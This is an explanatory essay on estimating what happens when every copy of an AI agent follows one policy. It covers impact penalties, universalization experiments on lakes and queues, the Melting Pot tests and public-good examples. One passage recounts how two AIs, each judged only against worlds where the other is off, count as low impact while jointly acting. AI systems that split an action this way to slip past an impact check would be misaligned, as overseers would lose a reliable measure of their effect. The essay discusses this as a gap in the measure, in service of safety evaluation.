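# Estimating what happens if every copy of an AI agent follows the same policy

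## Why the effect of one agent does not show the effect of all

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, for instance by choosing a route or booking a charging slot. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, possibly with some randomness. A developer can run many instances, or copies, of the same agent at once. Universal adoption is the hypothetical case in which every copy follows the policy being tested. A developer cannot learn what universal adoption would do just by watching one copy, because some kinds of damage appear only when many copies act.

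Copies given the same information tend to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a commute in which 50 agents running on one GPT model chose between two identical roads. A road takes about 20 minutes when nearly empty and 100 when everyone is on it. Each day the agents received a tip naming the road with less traffic the day before. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many other drivers would probably see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on the same road, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Few agents on the crowded road switched, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

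Safety methods for such agents mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that rates how things are going. OpenAI's *Part 1* introduces the field's vocabulary. A rollout is one simulated run of the environment from a starting state. An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the agent walks through it. With an impact penalty, the agent scores higher by going around. An agent told to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

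Such a penalty compares the result of this agent's action with a baseline in which the agent did not take that action, often one in which it did nothing (the no-op). The calculation leaves out the other copies' use of the same policy.

### Total utility and its three shapes

Let U(n) be the total utility of everyone affected when n agents perform an action. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) uses this function to study why people object to an act by asking, "What if everybody did that?" The paper distinguishes three kinds of social dilemma by the shape of U(n).

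In a threshold problem, such as overfishing, a few people can act without hurting anyone. Utility falls only as n, the number of people who act, rises through some intermediate range, which the psychologists call the harm threshold. If utility falls suddenly, the threshold is a single number.

In an aggregation problem, such as littering or armed robbery, every act does roughly the same damage, so U(n) falls steadily. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, U(n) is highest when everybody makes the same choice, whichever it is.

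A test on one agent correctly finds harm in an aggregation problem. In a threshold problem it finds no harm, because U(1) is at least as high as U(0). In a coordination problem it finds harm that would disappear if every agent adopted the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 drivers share a road and each pair driving on opposite sides lowers U by 1. If n of them drive on the left, U(n) = −n(20 − n). One driver moving to the left lowers U by 19, but if all 20 move together, U stays at 0.

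Real cases can combine steadily accumulating harm with a threshold. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* gives the example of a train passenger who jumps the turnstile. Each unpaid fare costs the operator about the same small sum, as in an aggregation problem, but if enough passengers don't pay, the operator goes bankrupt and nobody can ride.

### Twenty people and a lake

In one version of the fishery that Levine and colleagues describe, twenty people share a lake, a new hook catches more fish, and the fish population collapses if more than five people use it. The payoffs here are invented. Each user gains 1, and if the population collapses, each of the twenty people loses 10, whether or not they used the hook. The total payoff when n people use the hook is therefore U(n) = n for up to five users and U(n) = n − 200 for six or more.

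| Hook users, n | Gain to users | Loss from collapse | U(n) | Change made by the last user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 6 | 200 | −194 | −199 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | −180 | +1 |

(U(20) is a little higher than U(6) only because each extra user still collects 1 after the fish have gone, which is a crudity of the payoffs.)

Suppose the twenty people are instead twenty copies of a fishing agent, each with the simplest possible impact penalty, which equals any fall in total utility. If a copy calculates the penalty from U(1) − U(0), the difference is +1 and the penalty is zero. If it uses U(20) − U(0), the difference is −180 and the penalty is 180. If all twenty copies rely on the first calculation, they will all fish, and total utility will fall by 180.

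Letting the agent count the current users before it decides helps little, because only the sixth user's action makes things worse. Each later user adds 1 to the total.

### When single effects add up

The effect of n agents is always the sum of n steps:

U(n) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(n) − U(n − 1)]

If all the steps are equal, the sum is n times the first one. This is why single-agent testing works for aggregation problems. If one piece of litter lowers utility by 2, twenty pieces lower it by 40, and penalties on each agent for its own litter add up to the right total. That the steps are equal matters more here than that utility falls. In the lake example, the first step is +1, so multiplying by twenty gives a predicted gain of 20. The real sum has nineteen steps of +1 and one of −199, for a total of −180.

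Multiplying one agent's effect by the number of agents can also give a badly wrong estimate without any sudden collapse. In the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues, average travel time is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, where p is the share of agents on one of the roads. If 50 agents are split evenly and one changes roads, the average rises by 0.064 minutes, or about four seconds. Multiplying that by 25 predicts a rise of 1.6 minutes when all the agents on one road move to the other, but the actual rise is 40 minutes.

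Their experiments approximately measure U(n), where n is the number of agents that receive the warning while the rest see yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, median travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. A developer who tried the warning on five agents would have seen an improvement.

An agent that does not know how many others will act can calculate the expected value of its own effect. This is sound when the others act independently, but not when they are copies. In the lake, the expected effect of using the hook is 1 − 200q, where q is the probability that exactly five others use it, so the effect is negative whenever q exceeds 1 in 200. If each of the other nineteen independently uses the hook with probability ¼, q is about 0.2 and the expected effect is about −39. But if the other nineteen run the same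 deterministic policy on the same observations, either all of them use the hook or none do. Then q is zero and the expected effect of one more user is +1, even though the fish die if they all use it.

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) consider warehouse robots that each move shelves harmlessly but together block a narrow corridor that people need. They argue that single-agent methods do not carry over to groups of agents because they ignore the interactions that cause the side effect.

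*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) notes that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. It suggests making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This seems like the wrong remedy for the lake, because an agent that disregards the other nineteen would again compute U(1) − U(0).

The same paper deliberately uses this gap in an example where two AIs each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts as low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. Each would also count as low impact if their combined effect were harmful.

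### Five things to fix first

The question "What if all copies did this?" has no answer until someone specifies the set of copies, the policy, the baseline, the outcome measure and the time horizon. Changing any one of them can change the answer from "the lake is unharmed" to "the lake is ruined".

The effect of universal adoption depends on how many copies there are. In the lake example, it is worth 5 with five copies and −194 with six. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small language models competing for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The ratio of capacity to population determined whether diverse models that learn from experience overloaded the resource more or less often than simple identical agents, with the crossover near one half. Seven small models in a simple game are weak evidence for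 a general law, but a developer can often know this ratio before deployment. In the lake example, it is 5/20.

Deciding which agents count as copies is harder, because counting only exact duplicates would leave out other models that can respond similarly. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to two other model families, these also shifted away from the advertised road, though without settling on one road as the GPT agents did.

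One action is compatible with many rules. Levine and colleagues ask whether a man named John who uses the hook on July 17 is following the rule that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on July 17. A developer has the agent's actual policy and so avoids part of this problem, but must still work out what the policy does when every copy follows it. Suppose the policy is "use the hook if fewer than five others are using it". If the copies decide one after another, five use the hook and the lake survives. If they decide at the same moment, all twenty see nobody using the hook, so all twenty use it. If the policy is instead to use the hook with probability ¼, the average number of users is five, which the lake can survive, but with independent draws the number exceeds five about 38% of the time, and expected utility is about −72.

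The baseline so far has been U(0), the lake with no hooks. If the baseline is instead a lake where six people already use the hook, universal adoption improves the outcome by 14, because the baseline already includes the collapse. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on as their baseline. With twenty copies, that could mean one copy is off or all of them are, and only the second baseline shows the effect of all the copies together. A baseline can also be something other than inaction. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents queueing for water and compares a world where agents leave the line with one where everyone stays in it.

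Total utility is one of several possible outcome measures. Kwon and colleagues also measured how much longer agents had to wait, how many places they lost and how far apart the first and last finished. The choice of whose outcomes to count can by itself determine whether universal adoption appears harmful. In another case from Levine and colleagues, a tour-boat operator wants to use a motor oil that will kill the fish if everyone adopts it. His profits do not depend on the fish, so counting only those profits would miss the harm. Averages can also hide differences between groups. In the mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people that Ezaki and colleagues ran, trips averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people, but 71 minutes over all twenty.

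If the fish vanish at the end of the summer, a rollout that stops after a week will show twenty satisfied users and U(20) = 20. A longer rollout may not be enough if the evaluation discounts the future, as reinforcement learning commonly does. Suppose the users collect their gains at once and each week of delay shrinks a later loss by 10%. Then a collapse 22 or more weeks away no longer outweighs the gains, and universal adoption passes the evaluation. Krakovna and colleagues describe a small case of the same kind, in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks a few steps after the action ends.

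Even with all five fixed, the calculation can be difficult. *How do People Universalize?*, a study of how people reason about queue-jumping, describes a fully worked-out universalized world as extremely complex, since each person plans while anticipating everyone else's plans. There are three ways to do the calculation. The first is to count the agents that would act if they felt free to, and find U at that number. The second is to simulate the population with every agent following the policy, as Kwon and colleagues did with the queue. The third is to replace a very large population with a mean field, the distribution of its members' states and actions. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020), a mathematical paper on cooperating agents that learn, puts the error of this approximation on the order of 1/√N for N agents.

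## Counting the agents who would act if they were free to

The simplest of the three methods is to count the agents that would act if they were free to, usually a smaller number than the whole population. Levine and colleagues point out that society would collapse if everyone became a dentist. Taken literally, the question "What if everybody did that?" would therefore imply that being a dentist is wrong.

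The psychologists solve this by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act in question. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few people want to, so becoming a dentist passes the test. Skipping an election fails it, because voting takes time and many people would stay at home if they saw nothing wrong with it. They use the term "interested parties" for the people who would act if they felt free to, and write their number as nᵢ.

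*What if everybody did that?*, an earlier abstract by the same team (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues), defined universalization as everyone "similarly situated" to the actor doing the same. That avoids the dentist problem only if "similarly situated" includes wanting the same thing. For copies of an AI agent, the two definitions are nearly the same, because a policy already contains the conditions under which a copy acts. If 10,000 copies follow the policy "download the file when the user's question needs it", only the copies whose users ask such a question will download it.

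### From a head count to a judgment

The model compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, everyone feels morally constrained and nobody acts, so total utility is U(0). In the other, everyone feels free and all the interested parties act, so total utility is U(nᵢ). The probability that a person judges the action acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the judgment. At τ = 0 it has no effect, and at high values of τ the curve is almost a step. (The psychologists call τ a temperature, although in most formulas of this kind a higher temperature makes choices more random, and here it makes them less so.)

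The parameter β is a bias towards one answer when the two worlds are about equally good. If they are equally good, the probability of accepting the action is 50% at β = 0, 88% at β = −2 and 12% at β = 2. If τ is positive, people are more likely than not to accept the action when U(nᵢ) − U(0) exceeds β/τ.

In the lake example, where more than five users destroy the fish, U(3) = 3 if three people are interested. With β = 0, the probability that someone finds the hook acceptable is 57% when τ is 0.1 and 95% when τ is 1. If ten are interested, U(10) = −190 and the probability is practically zero at either value of τ. This result applies to each of the ten, even though any one of them would do no damage alone.

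A developer who wants to know whether a policy is harmful can compare U(nᵢ) with U(0). The developer doesn't need τ or β, which describe how people respond.

### Four rival models

Levine and colleagues compare their model with four others. In the outcome model, a person considers how many people are actually acting, nₐ, and judges the difference that one more person would make, U(nₐ + 1) − U(nₐ). If nobody is using the hook, that difference is +1, regardless of how many people would like to use it.

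The pessimistic outcome model assumes that all the interested parties will go ahead. The judgment then depends on U(nᵢ + 1) − U(nᵢ), the effect of adding one more user. The action is wrong only when nᵢ is near the harm threshold, because below it an extra user does no damage and above it the fish are lost anyway.

In the rule model, acceptability depends only on whether a rule forbids the action. In the norm model, acceptability falls as a larger share of the population thinks the action is wrong. The norm model doesn't depend on where the harm threshold lies, though it can look like universalization because people who want to act but refrain may seem to be obeying a norm.

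In the lake, with nobody yet using the hook and no rule against it, the five models look at these quantities:

| Model | What the judgment depends on | 3 interested | 5 interested | 10 interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | U(nᵢ) − U(0) | +3 | +5 | −190 |
| Outcome | U(1) − U(0) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Pessimistic outcome | U(nᵢ + 1) − U(nᵢ) | +1 | −199 | +1 |
| Rule | Whether a rule exists | No rule | No rule | No rule |
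| Norm | Share holding the norm, if every interested person refrains because of it | 15% | 25% | 50% |

Only universalization predicts that acceptance will fall once the number of interested parties passes the harm threshold and then stay low.

### What the experiments found

In study 1, Levine and colleagues tested whether people accept universalization as a reason why an act is wrong. They excluded 20 of 150 participants for inattention. The rest read twelve short stories about wrongdoing, each with four possible explanations of why the act was wrong. For threshold problems such as overfishing, 77% of responses endorsed the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, and no other explanation got more than 32%. But 52% of responses also endorsed it for harmful acts such as hitting someone, where it is an odd explanation to give. Endorsing the explanation is therefore weak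 evidence about how people reach their judgments.

Study 2a varied how many people were interested in an action but kept its real consequences the same. Twenty vacationers fish in a lake. If fewer than three of them use a new hook, it does no harm, but if more than seven use it, the fish population will be destroyed by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and asks each of the other nineteen whether they are interested. In one version, none of them is. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only user.

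When nobody else was interested, 76% of participants found John's action acceptable, compared with 44% when all nineteen others were interested. The outcome and rule models predict no difference, because John's hook has the same effect in both versions and no rule forbids it. The pessimistic model also predicts no difference, since one more user does no damage whether there are already zero users or nineteen. The result held when the researchers replaced the fish with mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams.

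This test does not rule out the norm model, because John could infer a norm from nineteen people who want something and refrain. Study 2b compared two versions of the story in which the same number of people refrained. In both, all twenty vacationers were interested in the hook, and everyone but John refrained out of loyalty to traditional fishing, without knowing of any limit. When the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook, 51% of participants accepted John's action. When there was no such limit, 93% accepted it.

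Neither experiment is enough alone. Study 2b does not exclude every outcome-based explanation, because someone who feared that John's own hook might do damage would also worry less on learning that the lake had no limit. Study 2a addresses this problem because the limit was the same in both of its versions.

Study 3 tested whose utility people count, using the tour-boat case, in which John's new motor oil threatens the fish but not his profits. Acceptance was 71% when interest in the oil was low and 42% when it was high. In a separate group of raters, 88% thought John would be no worse off if everyone used the oil, but only 14% thought the same of the fishermen. If participants had cared only about John's profits, their judgments should hardly have changed with the level of interest.

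The same result counts against a Kantian view that an action is wrong if everyone doing it would defeat the actor's own purpose. John would still achieve his purpose if everyone acted as he did, yet many participants objected. A developer who follows these judgments would have to estimate the effects on other people too, since the agent's own reward can stay high while they lose out.

Study 4 varied both the harm threshold and the number of interested people. For half the participants, damage to the lake began after four users and the fish were gone at seven. For the other half, damage began after ten and the fish were gone at thirteen. Each participant judged six cases, in which 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 people were interested, so eight people would be too many for the first lake but harmless to the second. Acceptance fell fastest where the number of interested people passed the lake's threshold,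 and a statistical model that included the threshold predicted the answers significantly better than one without it.

The psychologists then asked a separate group how much better or worse things would go with various numbers of users, and replaced the idealized U(n) in the formula with the average answers. This improved the fit, lowering the Akaike information criterion (lower is better) from 621 to 609. A gap of 12 is usually read as strong support for the version with the lower score. But this comparison is between two utility curves within the universalization model, and the psychologists fitted both versions only to participants whose answers changed with the number of interested parties. It doesn't show that universalization beats the rival models.

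In study 5, the psychologists told 191 children aged 4 to 11 stories such as one about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Either he is the only child who wants one, or all the children do but have decided to leave the path intact. For the first story they heard, the children accepted the action more often when nobody else was interested, and the researchers found no change with age. This is evidence against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that such reasoning appears only in adults, usually after philosophical training.

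The effect in children was small. Of the 180 who answered both stories, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the direction the model predicts, and 11 in the opposite direction. The researchers also ran fewer checks on the children's understanding than on the adults'.

All the adult percentages come from people who passed the control questions, which 39% of recruits failed in study 2a, 42% in study 2b and 50% in study 4. Some exclusions were unavoidable, because a participant who doesn't believe the others will refrain is judging a different case, but the exclusions mean that the results describe people who read attentively and accepted an artificial story.

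### Only a minority universalized

In study 4, 55% of participants found John's action acceptable regardless of the number of interested parties, and 18% always found it unacceptable. Only the remaining 27% changed their answer depending on the number. Studies 2a and 2b suggest that the share of people whose answer depends on the number is somewhat larger, because acceptance differed between conditions by 32 percentage points in study 2a and 42 in study 2b.

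The 27% may be too low. Levine and colleagues attribute the constant objectors' answers to rules, or to a belief that even one hook does damage, which 14.6% of raters held. But some of these objectors might also have taken "everybody" literally and imagined all twenty people using the hook, whatever their interest. That would be a kind of universalization, though it would still have the dentist problem. The 55% are harder to count as universalizers, because they seem to have considered only that John's hook harms nobody.

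Later studies found wider use of universalization in judgments about cutting in line. Kwon and colleagues simulated a queue for water and found that universalization helped predict the judgments of 64% of their participants. That figure isn't directly comparable with 27%, because it comes from a separate regression for each participant over 39 scenes, in which universalization could be one influence among several. The participants also had to imagine for themselves what would happen if everyone left the line, whereas the earlier studies told participants what would happen to the fish.

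In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about cutting in line at a deli, an airport and a bathroom, for reasons such as replacing a dropped spoon. They kept data from 301 of 407 participants. Of all the measures, the harm people expected from always allowing that kind of cutting had the strongest negative correlation with acceptability, according to Le Pargneux's review of this research, *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025). The same people rated both harm and acceptability, so those who disliked an act could have rated its consequences more harshly. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups.

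These extend the lake experiments to a new setting more than they repeat them, and Levine is an author of all three papers. Le Pargneux lists cultural variation in this kind of reasoning as an open question. Still, the share of people who universalize matters mainly for predicting or imitating human judgment, since U(nᵢ) would be just as far below zero if nobody reasoned this way.

### Whether the judgment is right

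Awad and colleagues describe their work as a contribution to descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right rather than what is right. The lake experiments are also descriptive. The fall in acceptance from 76% to 44% does not show that John does anything wrong, and the participants who accepted his action have a good argument. He knows that nobody else will use the hook, so the collapse will not happen. Condemning him requires a further moral premise, such as that nobody may claim a liberty he could not grant to everyone.

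Levine and three co-authors support such a premise in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They argue that the ideal moral judgment is the one rational people would agree to if they bargained, and that people use shortcuts to approximate it because bargaining over everything would take too long. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that AI systems do the same. This moral proposal needs a moral defense, which data about lakes and queues cannot provide.

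This defense matters less for copies of an AI agent than for John. In the experiments, the nineteen others refrain by stipulation, but copies that run the same unrestrained policy will not refrain. U(nᵢ) is therefore a forecast of what will happen when the developer releases the policy. Anyone who cares about outcomes has a reason to reject a policy that will destroy the lake, whatever they think of universalization as a moral principle.

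The objection still applies when other agents really would not act. Suppose a second company's agents would also use the hook if they could, but that company reliably blocks them. Counting them in nᵢ might lead the first developer to forbid something harmless.

The comparison with U(0) can also give poor advice even when the forecast is accurate. With ten interested parties, it rules out the hook for all of them and utility stays at 0, although five users would raise it to 5. A policy that gives five copies a permit therefore does better than both outcomes the model compares. The test can also be too lenient. If a collapse lowered each person's utility by only 0.4 instead of 10, ten users would produce a total of 10 − 8 = 2. The test permits this because 2 is more than 0, even though five users would produce 5.

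### Estimating the number of interested copies

A person is interested if they want to act when free to do so, and the nearest equivalent for a copy is that its policy chooses the action when no penalty or rule restrains it. A developer can estimate how many copies meet this condition at any moment from four numbers: how many copies are running, how many tasks each does per hour, what share of tasks leads to the action, and how long the action lasts.

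Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 copies of a research assistant each do six tasks an hour. One task in 200 leads to a download from a small online archive, and each download takes two minutes. The copies therefore start 300 downloads an hour, and on average ten are running at once. If the archive can handle fifteen, the policy looks acceptable. It would wrongly fail a test in which all 10,000 copies downloaded at once, just as dentistry would wrongly fail a test in which everyone became a dentist.

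The developer should estimate the share of tasks from what the copies would choose without restraint, because logs of what they have done can be misleading. In both versions of the lake example in study 2a, John would see no other users, although the number of people interested was zero in one and nineteen in the other. If the existing agents already run under a penalty, the developer can replay their recorded situations through the unrestrained policy and count its choices without carrying them out.

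The developer must also decide which actions to count together, and it is safest to group them by their effect on the shared resource. A copy that previews a file and a copy that checks whether it has changed may each occupy one of the archive's fifteen connections. If the developer counts only the actions labeled "download", the estimate will be too low. People and other companies' agents also take up connections, and those that will do so whatever the developer decides belong in both worlds. With four such outside users, the comparison is between U(4) and U(14).

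An average also doesn't show how downloads cluster in time. If copies start downloads independently, the number running at once varies around ten and exceeds fifteen about 5% of the time. If the copies react to the same event, the peak can be far higher. Suppose the archive publishes a new dataset at noon and 1% of the copies request it immediately. Those 100 requests add little more than 1% to the day's 7,200 downloads, but they arrive together at an archive that can handle fifteen at once. The developer needs to know how often copies meet the same situation at the same moment, and to average U over the possible counts, because calculating U at the average count would miss the noon overload.

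### Errors near the harm threshold

In the lake example, undercounting the interested parties by one doesn't change the verdict if there are really four, but if there are really six, it turns an expected gain of 5 into a loss of 194.

An agent can make that mistake by forgetting to count itself. In study 2a, Levine and colleagues counted only the other vacationers, so the zero or nineteen did not include John. When they asked raters about everyone's utility in study 4, they added one to each number for this reason. If a copy counts five interested others but leaves itself out, it will approve the action that destroys the fish.

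Sampling error can have the same effect. A log of 2,000 tasks would contain about ten downloads, give or take three, so if a developer estimates from it that an average of ten run at once, the true average could easily be seven or thirteen. Independent requests would overload the archive about 0.2% of the time if the average were seven, and about 24% if it were thirteen. A log of 200,000 tasks would reduce the margin of error on the estimated average to about 0.3. That precision is worth getting here, but would be unnecessary if the archive could handle a thousand downloads at once.

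A developer who can't get a better count should allow for error, and should lean toward a higher count when passing the threshold does far more harm than staying below it does good. Suppose the number of copies interested in the hook is either five or six, and q is the probability that it is six. The expected utility of letting them all act is 5(1 − q) − 194q, or 5 − 199q. This is negative whenever q exceeds about 2.5%, so even a developer who is 97% sure that only five copies are interested should not give them all the hook.

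## Running the policy in every simulated agent

Counting the interested copies is enough when the developer knows U(n) and nothing matters except how many copies act. But if eight agents leave a queue and head for the same well, the result also depends on where each one stands, who moves first and who gets in whose way. In such cases the developer can use policy substitution, which means giving the policy to every copy in a simulation and running it:

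1. Choose the set of copies, the people and other agents around them, and a range of starting states.
2. Give every copy the policy under test. Everyone else keeps their own way of acting.
3. Draw the randomness. Some of it is private, such as each copy's own coin flips, and some is shared, such as a power cut that hits all the copies at once.
4. Run the simulation up to the time horizon, then repeat it many times with new starting states and new draws.
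5. Score each rollout with the chosen outcome measure.
6. Run the baseline world from the same starting states, score it in the same way, and subtract.

With K pairs of rollouts, the estimated effect of universal adoption is

(1/K) Σₖ [U(wₖ) − U(bₖ)]

where wₖ is what happens in rollout k when every copy follows the policy, and bₖ is what happens in the matching baseline rollout.

Using the same random draws in both worlds, so that a power cut in one also happens in the other, gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores. If the score in each world has a standard deviation of 20, the difference has a standard deviation of about 28 with separate draws. If shared draws make the scores correlate at 0.9, that falls to about 9, and the developer needs a tenth as many rollouts for the same precision.

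Running the procedure with the policy in only some of the copies is also worthwhile. In the lake example, total utility is lower with six users than with all twenty.

In step 2, every agent runs the same policy, but agents in different positions observe different things and can therefore act differently. If the policy is "take the shortest free path to the water", the agent at the front of the line walks straight ahead, while the agent at the back may go around a tree. A simulation that made all eight agents turn left because one of them did would test a situation that no deployment could produce. The policy can be anything from a one-line rule to a language model, though rollouts with language models take far more compute.

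### Eight agents fetching water

Kwon and colleagues carried out the whole procedure on a small scale in their study of queue-jumping. Eight agents stand in line on a grid, and each must fetch a bucket of water and carry it to a store. An agent moves one square per time step, can't enter a square that holds a rock, a plant or another agent, and needs three steps to fill its bucket. The 39 maps differ in the number and width of paths to the water, the amount of room around it, and the number of water sources.

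In the universal world, every agent is free to leave the line. At each step an agent plans the shortest path to its next goal as if the other seven were going to stand still, takes one step, and plans again. The probability that it takes action a in state s is

π(a|s) = e^(−C(s,a)/T) / Σₐ′ e^(−C(s,a′)/T)

where C(s,a) is the cost of the shortest path that begins with a, and T sets the amount of randomness. The researchers tried six values of T from 0 to 1. At T = 0 the agents always took the shortest path and sometimes deadlocked. The researchers settled on 0.0001, which avoided the deadlocks and kept the agents efficient. If cost means the number of steps, a path that is one step longer gets e^(−10,000) times the weight of the shortest, so the randomness does almost nothing except choose between equally short paths.

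The agents move in the order of the original line, which stops two of them from entering the same square at once. In a narrow corridor the shortest path is often the next place in the line, so an agent that is free to leave may stay where it is.

To score a rollout, Kwon and colleagues add up the time all eight agents take, subtract this from the total when everyone stays in line, and divide by the time the last agent needs when everyone stays in line. Suppose staying in line takes 400 steps in total and the last agent finishes after 70. If the total rises to 470 when everyone is free to leave, the score is (400 − 470)/70 = −1. The division makes large and small maps comparable. The universalizability of leaving the line is the expected score:

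Univ(s₀) = E[M(w)]

Here s₀ is the starting state, w is one simulated history and M is the score. The researchers estimated the expectation by averaging five simulations per map.

On one map, the agents enter a narrow path two at a time, fill their buckets together and back out. One agent goes to the front of the line and enters after the first two. This reduces the total time and makes the finishing times more equal, but participants still judged it wrong. If all eight agents had headed straight for the well, everyone would have lost time. A developer who tested the policy on one agent and looked only at total time would have approved it.

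A group of 50 people watched clips of one agent leaving the line and estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all felt free to do so. Their average estimates correlated with the simulated values at r = 0.84. Another group of 49 judged whether the agent's action was acceptable. Kwon and colleagues predicted these judgments from universalizability and four actual effects of the action: the change in total time, the places others lost, the extra time they waited, and the change in inequality. Including universalizability lowered the model's Akaike information criterion from 326 to 314.

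That is good evidence that universalizability helps predict the moral judgments, but the real effects of the one agent's action mattered too. Leaving out the places others lost raised the criterion to 328, slightly more than leaving out universalizability did. The change in total time alone correlated more closely with the judgments (0.73) than universalizability did (0.65). The places others lost helped predict the judgments of 59% of participants, compared with 64% for universalizability.

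Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't predict one another's paths and steer around each other smoothly, as people probably would. The human estimates are also flawed. Some maps have identical starting positions and differ only in what happens when one agent leaves the line. The result of everyone leaving would be the same on each of these maps, but people's estimates of it shifted with the outcome they had just watched.

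The researchers also leave open which measure people apply to the imagined world. A version of universalizability based on extra waiting time fitted the moral judgments almost as well as the one based on total time (316 against 314), so 39 maps are too few to distinguish them. Versions based on inequality or lost places fitted little better than leaving universalizability out.

The r = 0.84 is less reassuring for a developer than it looks, because it measures how well the simulation agrees with people's guesses about what would happen. No one tested the simulation against eight real people who could all leave the line on these maps.

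### An all-copies test for trained agents

At least one public test suite for groups of learning agents includes tests that run the same policy in every agent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of games for two to sixteen players, with more than 80 test scenarios. Its motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or soon a majority. The fleet should drive well among strangers and also pass the test "what if everyone behaved like that?"

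Most of the scenarios mix the agents under test with unfamiliar background agents that the researchers trained separately. In resident mode the tested agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Universalization mode has no background agents. The researchers draw one policy from the trained population and give it to all N players. The result is the per-capita return, which is the players' average total reward:

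R̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ

Drawing the policy only once makes a large difference. In the other modes, the researchers draw each tested player's policy independently. With eight trained policies and eight players, all eight would get the same policy about once in two million games (8⁷ is 2,097,152), so a developer could run such tests for years without seeing how eight copies of one policy behave.

In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions going. Agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did well together and in the other scenarios, but scored low in universalization mode. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some of the agents had learned specialized policies that relied on the others behaving in a particular way. For instance, if one policy tends the first cycle and another tends the second, a mixed team keeps both running, but with eight copies of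 either policy, one cycle stops.

A low score can therefore mean that the copies fail to divide the work. In other games in the suite, it can mean that they destroy something they share. In *Commons Harvest*, for example, apples stop growing back once the players have picked a patch bare. One greedy agent can do well there if the others are restrained, but a full set of greedy copies would strip the patches. Both faults lower the per-capita return, so the developer has to look at the rollouts to tell which one occurred.

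Leibo and colleagues do not subtract a baseline, which policy substitution requires. Their scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, so a high score shows that a policy beat the other agents tested, but it might still leave the players worse off than if they had all done nothing.

The mode also can't detect harm to outsiders, because it includes no outsiders. Leibo and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that the background agents' rewards could indicate how trained agents might affect people, but those agents appear only in resident and visitor modes. A developer could combine the two ideas by giving every copy the same policy, keeping some background agents to represent people, and scoring both groups.

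*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is larger than the earlier edition, with over 50 games and 250 scenarios, but its evaluation protocol names only the resident and visitor modes. The protocol allows one trained agent to fill several places in the same game, so some tests will include several copies by chance. The new edition also gives players roles that affect what they can see and do, and researchers submit policies for each role. If the roles need different policies, giving every player the same policy is no longer a complete instruction.

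### Acting alike in different positions

Economists face this problem when they model people who ask what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. In *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, Grillo (2026) uses the term "likeness relation" for a rule that determines which actions of different players count as the same. He shows with a small example how much depends on which rule is used.

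Two players have incomes of 1 and 3. Each pays part of their income towards a public good and keeps the rest. Each player's payoff is the total paid in multiplied by what that player keeps. If each considers only their own payoff, the poorer player pays nothing and the richer pays 1.5, which gives them payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

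If "alike" means paying the same amount, the poorer player wants both to pay 0.5, and the richer player wants both to pay 1.5, which is more than the poorer player has. If "alike" means paying the same share of income, they agree on half, but the poorer player then ends up with 1, less than at the Nash equilibrium.

Grillo's own proposal is that actions are alike if together they give both players the same gain over the Nash equilibrium.

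| Rule | Payments | Payoffs | Change from the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each for themselves (Nash) | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.25 | – |
| Same share of income | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 3 | −0.5 and +0.75 |
| Same gain | 0.1875 and 1.8125 | 1.625 and 2.375 | +0.125 each |

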